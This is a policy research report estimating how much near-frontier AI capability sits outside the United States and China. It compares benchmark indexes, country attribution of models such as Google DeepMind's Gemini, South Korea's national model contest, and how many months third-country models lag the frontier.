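# How much near-frontier AI capability lies outside the United States and China

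## What counts as AI capability held outside the United States and China?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's leading general-purpose AI models, which can write text and code and carry out long tasks on a computer. To regulate such a model, a government needs power over the company that trains it, the people who work there, or the data centres where it runs. An agreement between the United States and China would cover only what their governments have power over. A laboratory in Paris or a data centre in Abu Dhabi might fall outside it, which would leave a large gap if such places hold a large share of the world's AI capability.

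Estimating the share of near-frontier AI capability held outside the United States and China requires deciding what to measure, how far below the best model to keep counting, and which country to credit when a company has its offices in one country and its owner in another. Here, "third country" means any country other than the United States and China.

### Capability, computing power and open weights

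Model capability is the most direct measure and the hardest to estimate. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers. But a benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and different models are tested on different benchmarks. To address these problems, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, and the model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Estimating all these values together lets researchers compare two models with no benchmarks in common, using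 other models whose benchmarks overlap with both.

Epoch AI sets the index's scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can finish in about half of its attempts.

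The index has some weaknesses for comparing countries. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of downloadable models tune harder for benchmarks, which would inflate the scores of much of what Chinese and French companies release. Scores also change whenever Epoch refits the data. In one Epoch AI table, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by two points; in a later one, GPT-5.2 leads by a quarter of a point. Epoch then switched the index to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*. A difference of a point or two between models is best treated as a tie.

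The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of tests that the firm Artificial Analysis runs itself. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, in four equally weighted groups: knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The firm changes the tests from version to version, so scores from old and new versions are not comparable. Nearly all of the index is in English, and the firm reports ability in other languages separately, so a developer in Seoul or Paris gets no credit here for a model that is unusually good at Korean or French.

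Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). Outsiders usually have to estimate it. Epoch AI does so in two ways for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The first method counts about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta used 2 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The second method uses the hardware. Training took 1.72 million chip-hours on chips capable of 312 trillion operations a second, and running at 40% of that speed they would perform 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 9%, which is good agreement for this kind of work. Meta had published the inputs for this model, but Epoch has a training-compute figure for only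 38% of the 3,731 models in its database, and lacks one for many of the best recent models.

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Analysts use the unit to add up the capacity of chips with different speeds, but it does not measure how much work the chips do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, equal to 2 million H100s. Each TPU therefore counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. Earlier that year, Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, put global capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has about 700,000.

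Open-weight output is the third measure. A model's weights are its parameters after training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can download, run and alter the model, and can keep doing so whatever later happens to the developer. With a closed model, customers send requests to the developer's servers and never hold the model. Epoch sorts the licences for open-weight models into unrestricted, restricted use and non-commercial. There is no obvious way to total open-weight output, and which country leads can depend on whether one counts models, counts downloads or compares the scores of each country's best release.

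A country can do well on one of these measures and score nothing on another. For example, it might host a huge data centre run by an American company but train no model of its own.

### How close to the frontier is close enough?

A frontier model is one at or very near the highest measured capability at a given date. Definitions vary even within Epoch AI. Its database documentation defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute at release, while a page introducing its model explorer uses the top ten. The ECI measures capability instead of training compute, and it can be used to express a model's distance from the frontier in time. A model's lag is the number of months between the date the frontier first reached that model's score and the model's release.

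In this report, a model is frontier-adjacent if its lag is no more than 12 months. No law or technical standard sets this cutoff, and a different one would include different developers. Four releases from 2026 illustrate this, using scores and dates from Epoch AI and lags calculated from them.

| Model and developer | Released | ECI | Frontier first reached that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
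| Kimi K3, Moonshot (China) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5 March 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, DeepSeek (China) | 31 July 2026 | 154.4 | 11 December 2025 | 8 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia (US) | 4 June 2026 | 143.1 | 31 March 2025 | 14 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral AI (France) | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | 17 December 2024 | 16 months |

With a six-month limit, only Moonshot qualifies from this group. A twelve-month limit adds DeepSeek, and an eighteen-month limit adds Nvidia and Mistral. Mistral is then the only third-country developer on the list.

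Lags of this kind change in jumps because the frontier score rises in jumps. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored a sixth of a point below OpenAI's o1, the model that set the frontier in December 2024. If it had scored a sixth of a point above o1, it would have been compared with the next frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the end of March 2025, and its lag would have fallen from 16 months to 13. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the Mistral model runs up to 145.3, and even that score would leave it a little over 12 months behind, just outside the 12-month line.

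The right limit depends on what an agreement is for. If the two governments mainly want to stop racing each other, only developers who could take the lead matter, and even six months may be longer than necessary. If they want to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading, a developer 18 months behind still matters because it would reach that ability 18 months later. Twelve months is a compromise between these two aims.

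### Which country does a model belong to?

There are at least four ways to decide, and each points to a different kind of power over the developer.

The developer's headquarters is the easiest location to look up, and it usually identifies the government that licenses and taxes the company. The parent company's home country is a better guide to who can overrule the developer, since the parent has to obey its own government and can pass orders down to a subsidiary abroad. The staff's location shows where the know-how is. If a laboratory's owner shut it down, its researchers could start again nearby under someone else. The government of the country where the chips are located can send inspectors or cut the power. A company from one country can train its models in another, so the chips' location may have little to do with where the headquarters, parent company and staff are.

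Published datasets use different rules to assign models to countries. Epoch AI records the country or countries of the organisation that built a model. Our World in Data, a statistics site, reworks Epoch's records on large models. Its *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* counts a model once for every country in which its authors' institutions sit, so the national totals can add up to more than the number of models. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* avoids this double counting by dividing a model's training compute equally among its countries, but it leaves out any model without a numeric compute estimate. Two of the best models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, would therefore add nothing to any country's share, because Epoch AI lists their compute as unknown.

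### The case of Google DeepMind

For most developers, these rules give the same answer. OpenAI is American on every test that concerns the company itself, and Mistral AI is French. Google DeepMind is the important exception because it makes the Gemini models.

DeepMind was founded in London in 2010, and Fortune (2025) reports that its headquarters are still there. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it in 2023 with Google Brain, its research group in California. According to the British company's accounts for 2024, DeepMind does research for other companies in the group and depends on them for some of its specialist staff. The developer is therefore British by headquarters, American by parent company, and a mix of the two by staff.

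Epoch AI's country labels have changed accordingly. The table behind its comparison of American and Chinese models lists Gemini under both the United States and the United Kingdom. A later table lists some of the same models under the United States alone. Epoch AI uses the United Kingdom alone only for DeepMind's work from before the merger, such as Gopher (2021) and Chinchilla (2022), which its table on the pace of progress still lists that way.

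In the headline of the first comparison, Epoch AI states that every frontier model since 2023 was developed in the United States. But Gemini 3 Pro, which has the joint label, ranked first of 147 models when it came out in November 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page. The headline is true only if a model labelled with two countries counts as American.

Eighteen models set a new overall record on the ECI between March 2023 and June 2026, according to Epoch AI's dated scores. OpenAI made thirteen of them, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The third-country share of the frontier therefore depends entirely on which country the two Google DeepMind models are assigned to.

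| Label for Google DeepMind's models | Third-country share of the 18 records |
|---|---|
| United States alone | 0% |
| Both countries, half a model each | 6% |
| Both countries, full credit to each | 11%, with the United States still at 100% |
| United Kingdom alone | 11% |

The share is smaller if records are weighted by how long they lasted. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days and Gemini 3 Pro for 23, together about 3% of the whole period. On Epoch's older scores, GPT-5.2 did not overtake Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro would have held the record for longer. The share is much larger if developers are counted instead. Three companies set all the records, so either none or a third of them are outside the two countries, depending on which country Gemini's developer is assigned to.

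For an agreement between Washington and Beijing, it seems right to count Google DeepMind as American, because Google owns it and the US government can require Google to comply. That label would mislead anyone asking a different question, such as what Britain could obstruct, or what it could rebuild if Google left. DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, which gives the British government real leverage over it, and an agreement that ignored this could run into trouble.

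### Countries that host no frontier developer

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies AI rules in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. It calls them "AI middle powers", meaning that they host no frontier developer but still have influence as markets, as makers of rules that their neighbours copy, or as participants in international talks. Earlier writers reserved the term for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped the wealth condition because countries such as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding rules in the sample. Every government in the group has to deal with models made elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax".

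In this report, a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. The threshold comes from a 2025 California law, Senate Bill 53. France and Canada are the boundary cases. The French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute is below the threshold.

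This definition is useful for studying regulation but poorly suited to measuring capability, partly because it settles the answer in advance. A third country that acquired a frontier developer would no longer count as a middle power. The list of middle powers also includes the United Kingdom. Under a headquarters test, that is correct only if Gemini's developer is taken to be Google in California rather than Google DeepMind in London, or if no published estimate puts a Gemini model over the threshold.

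The compute threshold is a bigger problem than the headquarters rule. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which set a new capability record in August 2025, used 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it marks as speculative. That is below the California threshold, as are its estimates for leading Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵ and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴. The American model that clearly exceeds the threshold is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶, which is also a speculative figure. Applied strictly, the test might make China a middle power too, unless a Chinese developer had crossed the threshold by July 2026 and a published estimate showed it. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", and GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max both exceed it.

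## How capable are the best models built in other countries?

The highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China in late 2026 is Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral AI released in October. It scores 26 on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The best Chinese model scores 46, and the best American models score above 60.

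### Scores on the current index

The American scores in the table below date from mid-November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists at 57, so the newer model scores about 62. Gemini 4 Neon's score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The Chinese, Emirati and Canadian scores date from the end of October and come from LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies Artificial Analysis' scores daily.

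| Country | Model | Developer | Score | Points below GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 0 |
| United States | Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 | 1 |
| United States | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 3 |
| China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 | 16 |
| China | Qwen3.8 Max | Alibaba | 34 | 28 |
| China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 32 | 30 |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 26 | 36 |
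| United Arab Emirates | K2 Horizon | Institute of Foundation Models | 18 | 44 |
| Canada | Command A+ | Cohere | 6 | 56 |
| South Korea, Japan, India | no score | | | |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all of these, so it scores at least 62. Small gaps mean little, because the published scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each rose by a point between late October and mid-November, although neither was a new model. Cohere's model is also older than the others; it came out in May.

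The table counts Google as American. If it counted Google DeepMind as British because its headquarters are in London, the best model from outside the United States and China would be Gemini 4 Neon, one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra. No other choice of country label changes the answer nearly as much.

A score on this index is roughly the percentage of work a model does correctly. On most of the nine tests, the score is the share of tasks the model completes. Of the tests scored differently, AA-Briefcase, which consists of office projects that span several weeks, has the most weight. Artificial Analysis rates the results on an Elo scale, as used in chess, and converts each rating to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. Gemini 4 Neon's rating of 1700 becomes 0.6, and because the test has a weight of 15%, it adds 9 points to the model's total of 61. Mistral Large 4's score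 of 26 means it earned roughly a quarter of the available credit, on tests hard enough that the best models in the world earn less than two thirds.

Mistral's model also scores lower than American models running at cheaper settings. Many models let the user choose how much computation to spend on a task. At its lowest setting, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 and costs $0.98 per task, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when it launched version 5. Mistral Large 4 scores 26 and costs $2.06 per task.

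At the end of October, LLMBase listed version 5 scores for models from 20 developers, none of them in South Korea, Japan or India. This does not show that models from those countries would score low. The list is incomplete, since it omits Mistral Medium 3.5, which Artificial Analysis scores at 5, and Artificial Analysis does not run every older model on its new tests. South Korean models do have scores on earlier versions of the index, but comparing those scores with Mistral's 26 would give the wrong answer.

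### Why scores from different versions cannot be compared

In August 2026, Motif 3, a model from the South Korean startup Motif Technologies, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index. In early October, Mistral Large 4 Preview, a trial release of the French model, scored 38 (Downing, 2026, *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). Yet Artificial Analysis announced at the time that Mistral had made France home to the most intelligent model outside the United States and China. The scores come from different versions of the index; Motif's is from version 4.1.1, and Mistral's is from version 4.3.2, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026).

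The next table follows six models from one version to another. Both scores for Solar Pro 2, a model from the South Korean startup Upstage, appeared in The Asia Business Daily's *Korean Models Stand Out in the Era of Sovereign AI* and *Naver Cloud Inference AI Model Listed on Global Benchmark*. The earlier score for Mistral Large 3 comes from an Artificial Analysis post that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX republished, and the later one comes from Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*. The newsletter The Code archived the September scores.

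| Model | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Pro 2 | 58 (July 2025) | 38 (December 2025) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23 (March 2026) | 9 (October 2026, just before version 5) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (August 2026) | 51 (September 2026, version 4.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 (August 2026) | 23 (October 2026, version 5) |
| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 38 (early October 2026, version 4.3.2) | 25 (late October 2026, version 5) |
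| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (September 2026, version 4.3) | 57 (October 2026, version 5) |

Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index because models become too capable for them. In January 2026, version 4.0 dropped three tests that AI companies had long cited in their marketing, VentureBeat reported. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced another test that the best models had nearly mastered. It also doubled the weight of tests whose questions or answers are kept private so that developers can't train models on them, bringing it to 40% of the index. Version 5 raised that share to 60%.

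Each change shifts the scores of strong and weak models by different amounts. If one model gets 95% on an easy test and another gets 90%, the test adds almost nothing to the gap between them. Version 5 introduced Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 13%. Because the test has a weight of 15%, it alone adds 7.5 points to the gap between the two models.

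Scores from one version therefore can't be converted to the next by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. GPT-6 Astra gained four points on version 5, while Mistral's preview lost 13. The gap between them roughly doubled, from about 15 points to 32, although neither model had changed.

Harder tests can also hide a developer's progress. K-EXAONE, a model from South Korea's LG AI Research, scored 32 in January 2026, according to The Korea Times (2026). Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, scored 31 in August despite being more than three times as large, but it may well be a much better model. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time, which puts models on one continuous scale.

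### South Korea's national model contest

The South Korean government runs a contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, to decide which developers to support with chips and money. Four teams took part in the second round, which ended on 18 August 2026. Two were startups, Motif and Upstage, and two, SK Telecom and LG AI Research, belong to large business groups. Kim (2026) reported in *Top AAII Motif Eliminated* that the government eliminated Motif, although its model had the best index score by a wide margin.

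The contest measured much more than capability. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert judgments for 35 and user ratings for 25. Of the benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis index and 15 from tests of Korean, mathematics, safety and five other areas, run by South Korea's National Information Society Agency (NIA).

Ten outside experts judged the teams' technology and results, as well as their plans and the wider benefits they promised. The user ratings came from 49 heads of AI startups, who could award up to 15 points, and 185 members of the public, who could award up to 10. The startup heads tried websites the teams built around their models.

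The Ministry of Science and ICT published the full results nine days later, after Motif asked for them. Kim (2026) reports them in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*.

| Team | Index score | Index points (of 25) | NIA tests (of 15) | Experts (of 35) | Startup heads (of 15) | Public (of 10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35.0 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 70.6 |
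| Upstage | 37.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31.0 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 11.3 | 7.6 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47.4 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 65.8 |

Each point on the index was worth a quarter of a point in the contest. Motif scored 16 points higher on the index than LG, the last team to advance, which put it 4.1 points ahead in the contest. But it trailed LG by 4.8 points on user ratings, 2.4 on expert judgments and 0.1 on the NIA tests, so it finished 3.2 points behind.

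Motif finished last because of the user ratings. Without them, it would have come second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have come last. The way the ministry converted index scores into points mattered less. No model in the world scored above 63 on the index that month, so no team could have come close to the full 25 points. But if the ministry had given 25 points for a score of 63 and scaled the other scores to match, Motif would still have finished last, by less than a point.

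Ryu Je-myeong, a vice minister, called Motif's technical abilities outstanding but said it had done worse than the others on usability and applicability. Motif argues that the user ratings were unfair because people who know which company built a model may favour a famous name over a startup. The startup heads gave Motif an average of 2.8 out of 5 and SK Telecom 3.9, and the public's ratings were similar. But Upstage is also a startup, and both groups gave it about 3.6, so fame is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A poor website could also have lowered the ratings of a good model, so Motif's elimination is weak evidence about what its model can do.

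The index scores are better evidence on that point, and they show South Korea behind both leading countries. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 points that month, while Motif scored 47, or 75% of the leader's score. The project's original goal was 95% of the performance of the world's best models, which would have required more than 57 points, according to Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026).

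Several downloadable Chinese models scored higher than Motif 3. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 with less than a tenth of Motif 3's 314 billion parameters. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored one point higher than Qwen, according to Willison's *9 posts tagged "artificial-analysis"*. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which is almost the same size as Motif 3, had scored 50 at the end of July. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came within three points of Claude Fable 5 in July, when Fable 5 was Anthropic's top model on the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

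Motif's result was still strong for a small company. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that Motif 3 was comfortably ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines' Inkling, two leading American open-weight models. Upstage released a better model, Solar Pro 4, soon after the contest. It scored 42, and Money Today (2026) reported that Solar Pro 4 and Motif 3 had the two highest scores outside the United States and China. According to Edaily, Artificial Analysis described South Korea as "a clear third place" in the global AI competition.

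Other models' scores give a rough idea of how Motif 3 would score on version 5. Qwen 3.8 27B, which scored five points above Motif 3 in August, scores 20 on version 5. Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, which scored below Motif 3, now score about 12. If Motif 3 kept its place among them, it would score between 12 and 20, below Mistral Large 4 and close to the Emirati model K2 Horizon. This is only an estimate, because models with equal scores on one version can score differently on the next. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the Mistral preview both scored 38 in early October, but they differ by between two and three points on version 5.

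### How many developers are close to the frontier?

No third-country developer has a model within 30 points of the top score on version 5, which was Gemini 4 Carbon's 59.4 at the end of October. The table below counts developers by how far their best model was from that score. The counts use LLMBase's copy of the scores and treat Google as American.

| Distance from the top score | American developers | Chinese developers | Third-country developers |
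|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 points | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 20 points | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Within 30 points | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Within 35 points | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Within 45 points | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Any score | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Mistral was the only developer outside the United States and China within 35 points of the top score, and it ranked 14th of the 20 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 has since raised the top score to at least 62, so Mistral is now at least 36 points behind. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi is the second developer in the last column, and Cohere is the third.

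The count was higher on the August scores. Motif was 16 points behind the leader, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 was 21 behind, SK Telecom was 28 behind and LG was 32 behind. One third-country developer was therefore within 20 points, and three were within 30. The drop of three developers in two months does not show that other countries lost capability, because Version 5 widens the gap between strong and weak models and the South Korean models have no score on it. A limit stated in points is useful only for comparing developers on the same version at the same time.

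The countries rank in the same order in both versions. The best American model scores highest, the best Chinese model scores well above any model from a third country, and several Chinese developers rank above the top third-country developer. On version 5, eight Chinese companies outscore Mistral. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore include the developers of all the highest-scoring models, if Google counts as American.

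### What the averages leave out

Tuning to well-known tests could explain part of why open-weight models fell further behind the top model on version 5. The best open-weight model trailed by three points on version 4.3, but on version 5 the best, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 12. (Artificial Analysis counted it as open-weight although Moonshot had not yet released the weights.) If these models had been tuned to public tests, they would do worse on private ones.

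The results on individual tests only partly support that explanation. Two of Kimi K3.1 Pro's largest deficits are on public tests. It scores 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Developers probably had little time to tune for Terminal-Bench-Science, but HLE-Diamond is a revised version of an older test. On AA-Briefcase, whose questions are private, Kimi's rating of 1678 is not far below the best model's 1812. The difficulty of the new tests seems to explain the wider gap at least as well as tuning.

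A different concern with AA-Briefcase is that American models grade it. Artificial Analysis uses three models as judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce bias towards models from the same family. But all three could still favour American models' style of writing and analysis, which would lower the scores of models built elsewhere. Any such bias is probably small, since in October Kimi K3.1 Pro received a higher rating than Gemini 4 Carbon, which was then first on the overall index.

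Tests in other languages could also change the ranking of third-country models. Motif led LG by 16 points on the mostly English index but scored slightly below LG on the NIA tests, which include Korean. However, all four teams earned between 85% and 89% of the available points on the NIA tests, so the tests may have been too easy to separate the models.

A model can also trail on the average and still be very strong in one ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other command-line work, despite its 12-point deficit on the overall index. For an agreement meant to control a particular danger, such as automated hacking, a test of that ability matters more than the average. Mistral describes Large 4 as leading open-weight models in coding and defensive security. The preview did well on one security test, scoring 82%, but only tied with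 Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash on Artificial Analysis's broader Cyber Index, at 50 points. The Z.ai model is slightly ahead on the main index. Based on these results, Mistral is about level with a second-tier Chinese model in security and well behind the American leaders on the main index.

Finally, Artificial Analysis can score only the models it can use. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on 28 October while Google was offering it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but a model that a company keeps entirely to itself does not appear in the ranking. Each developer's best published score is therefore a minimum for the capability of the models it has built. If American companies are holding back stronger models than those held back by Mistral and the South Korean developers, the real gap is wider than the gap in published scores.

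## How many months behind are they, and how has that changed since 2023?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the leading model from outside the United States and China was about three months behind the frontier in July 2024 and about 16 months behind in April 2026. Motif 3 from South Korea and Mistral Large 4 from France have probably cut the lag since then to between 8 and 12 months. This range is an estimate because Epoch AI's September 2026 table has no score for either model.

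### Turning a score into a lag

The simplest way to measure a lag is to count the months since the release of the first frontier model that scored at least as high. The lags given earlier use this method, which requires all scores to come from the same version of the index. Unless otherwise noted, the lags below are calculated from a table that Epoch AI built from its data of 1 September 2026.

Mistral Medium 3, for example, came out on 7 May 2025 and scores 135.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the summer of 2024, scores 130.0. The first frontier model to reach Medium 3's level was OpenAI's o1-mini, which was released on 12 September 2024 and scores 136.6. Medium 3 came out 237 days later, a lag of about eight months.

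Epoch also gives each score a 90% interval, which it estimates by refitting the index to many random samples of the benchmark results. Medium 3's interval runs from 132.0 to 136.5. Both ends fall between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, so the lag is eight months at either end.

Older Epoch tables give nearly the same score for Medium 3 but a much worse lower limit.

| Epoch AI table | Medium 3's score | 90% interval | Lag at the score | Lag at the bottom of the interval |
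|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | 134.9 | 124.9 to 136.5 | 8 months | 26 months |
| Late May 2026 | 135.4 | 126.5 to 140.4 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 1 September 2026 | 135.3 | 132.0 to 136.5 | 8 months | 8 months |

In the Epoch AI table from the start of 2026, the bottom of the interval is just below GPT-4's score, so the matching date moves back to March 2023. The 26-month figure therefore reflected uncertainty in the data at the time, and it no longer appears in the newest table.

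Some lags are still very uncertain. Mistral Large 2, from July 2024, scores 127.5, with an interval from 122.6 to 129.2, which puts it between one and 16 months behind. The range is wide because the highest score barely rose for a year. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, was only a third of a point higher.

### How much the method matters

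Measuring a model's lag from the next frontier model above its score tends to give a shorter figure than measuring from the next one below. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, 4.4 months behind by the first method and 5.3 by the second. A third option is to fit a line through the scores of successive frontier models and measure from the date the line reached the model's score, which puts Kimi K3 6.1 months behind. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they don't depend on when a particular company released a model, though they can hide a real break in the trend.

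Epoch's comparison of American and Chinese models uses a slightly different rule. It treats models scoring within one point of each other as equal, and finds the last time the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. The next table uses this rule, counting from the release of the last record-setting model that was no more than one point ahead.

The table's trend-line column uses two lines that Epoch fitted. One covers models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and rises 6 points a year. The other starts in September 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and rises 14 points a year.

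| Model | From the first frontier model to reach the score | From the last record-setter no more than a point ahead | From Epoch's trend lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) | 3 months | 3 months | 8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3 (May 2025) | 8 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | 16 months | 16 months | 15 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 4 months | 5 months | 5 months |

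The methods disagree most about Mistral Large 2. The trend line reached that model's score in November 2023, but no actual model did until April 2024. For Medium 3, the one-point rule gives a longer lag because o1-mini is 1.3 points ahead, too far to count as equal, so the rule measures from the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three methods put Medium 3.5 at least 15 months behind.

Medium 3 was eight months behind the frontier but only three months behind models without reasoning, which first reached its score in February 2025. Mistral released its first reasoning models, the Magistral series, a month after Medium 3. Most of the eight-month lag therefore came from OpenAI's jump with reasoning models.

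The faster pace since 2024 also means that the same gap in points represents fewer months. An eight-point gap equals 16 months of progress at 6 points a year, but only about seven months at 14 points a year. A developer that stays the same number of months behind will fall further behind in points as the frontier speeds up.

All of these lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was where the other developer is now. A forward-looking lag measures how long the other developer takes to reach the current frontier. The two can be very different. Mistral Large 2 became the first third-country model to pass GPT-4's score 16 months after GPT-4 came out, but its backward-looking lag that day was only three months because the frontier had moved so little in between. The forward-looking lag is more useful for an agreement meant to keep a dangerous ability from spreading,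 but it requires a forecast. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will take about 11 months, twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

### The choice of index matters more

A model's lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index can be very different from its lag on ECI. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) matched each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model that scored at least as high on version 4.1 of the index. The table compares three of those lags, and the lag scaling01 calculates for Kimi K3 on the same index, with lags calculated from ECI scores.

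| Model | Released | Lag on Artificial Analysis's index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |

These Chinese developers have almost caught up since 2024 on one index, but on the other they were further behind in mid-2026 than at the end of 2024. The results probably differ partly because the Artificial Analysis index gave 58% of its weight to coding and agent tasks, as scaling01 points out, and Chinese developers have worked hard on those. Older models also score so low on its current tests that their order is partly noise, as yaroslavvb notes for models from 2023.

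The ECI seems better suited to comparisons over several years, because it can link old models to new ones. The Artificial Analysis index is a good guide to which current models are useful for everyday work. Lags from the two indexes should not be mixed in one series.

### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. The gap was much shorter for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

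Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. The four-month figure uses a generous rule, under which an open-weight model has caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the index. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The open-weight and Chinese figures overlap heavily, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

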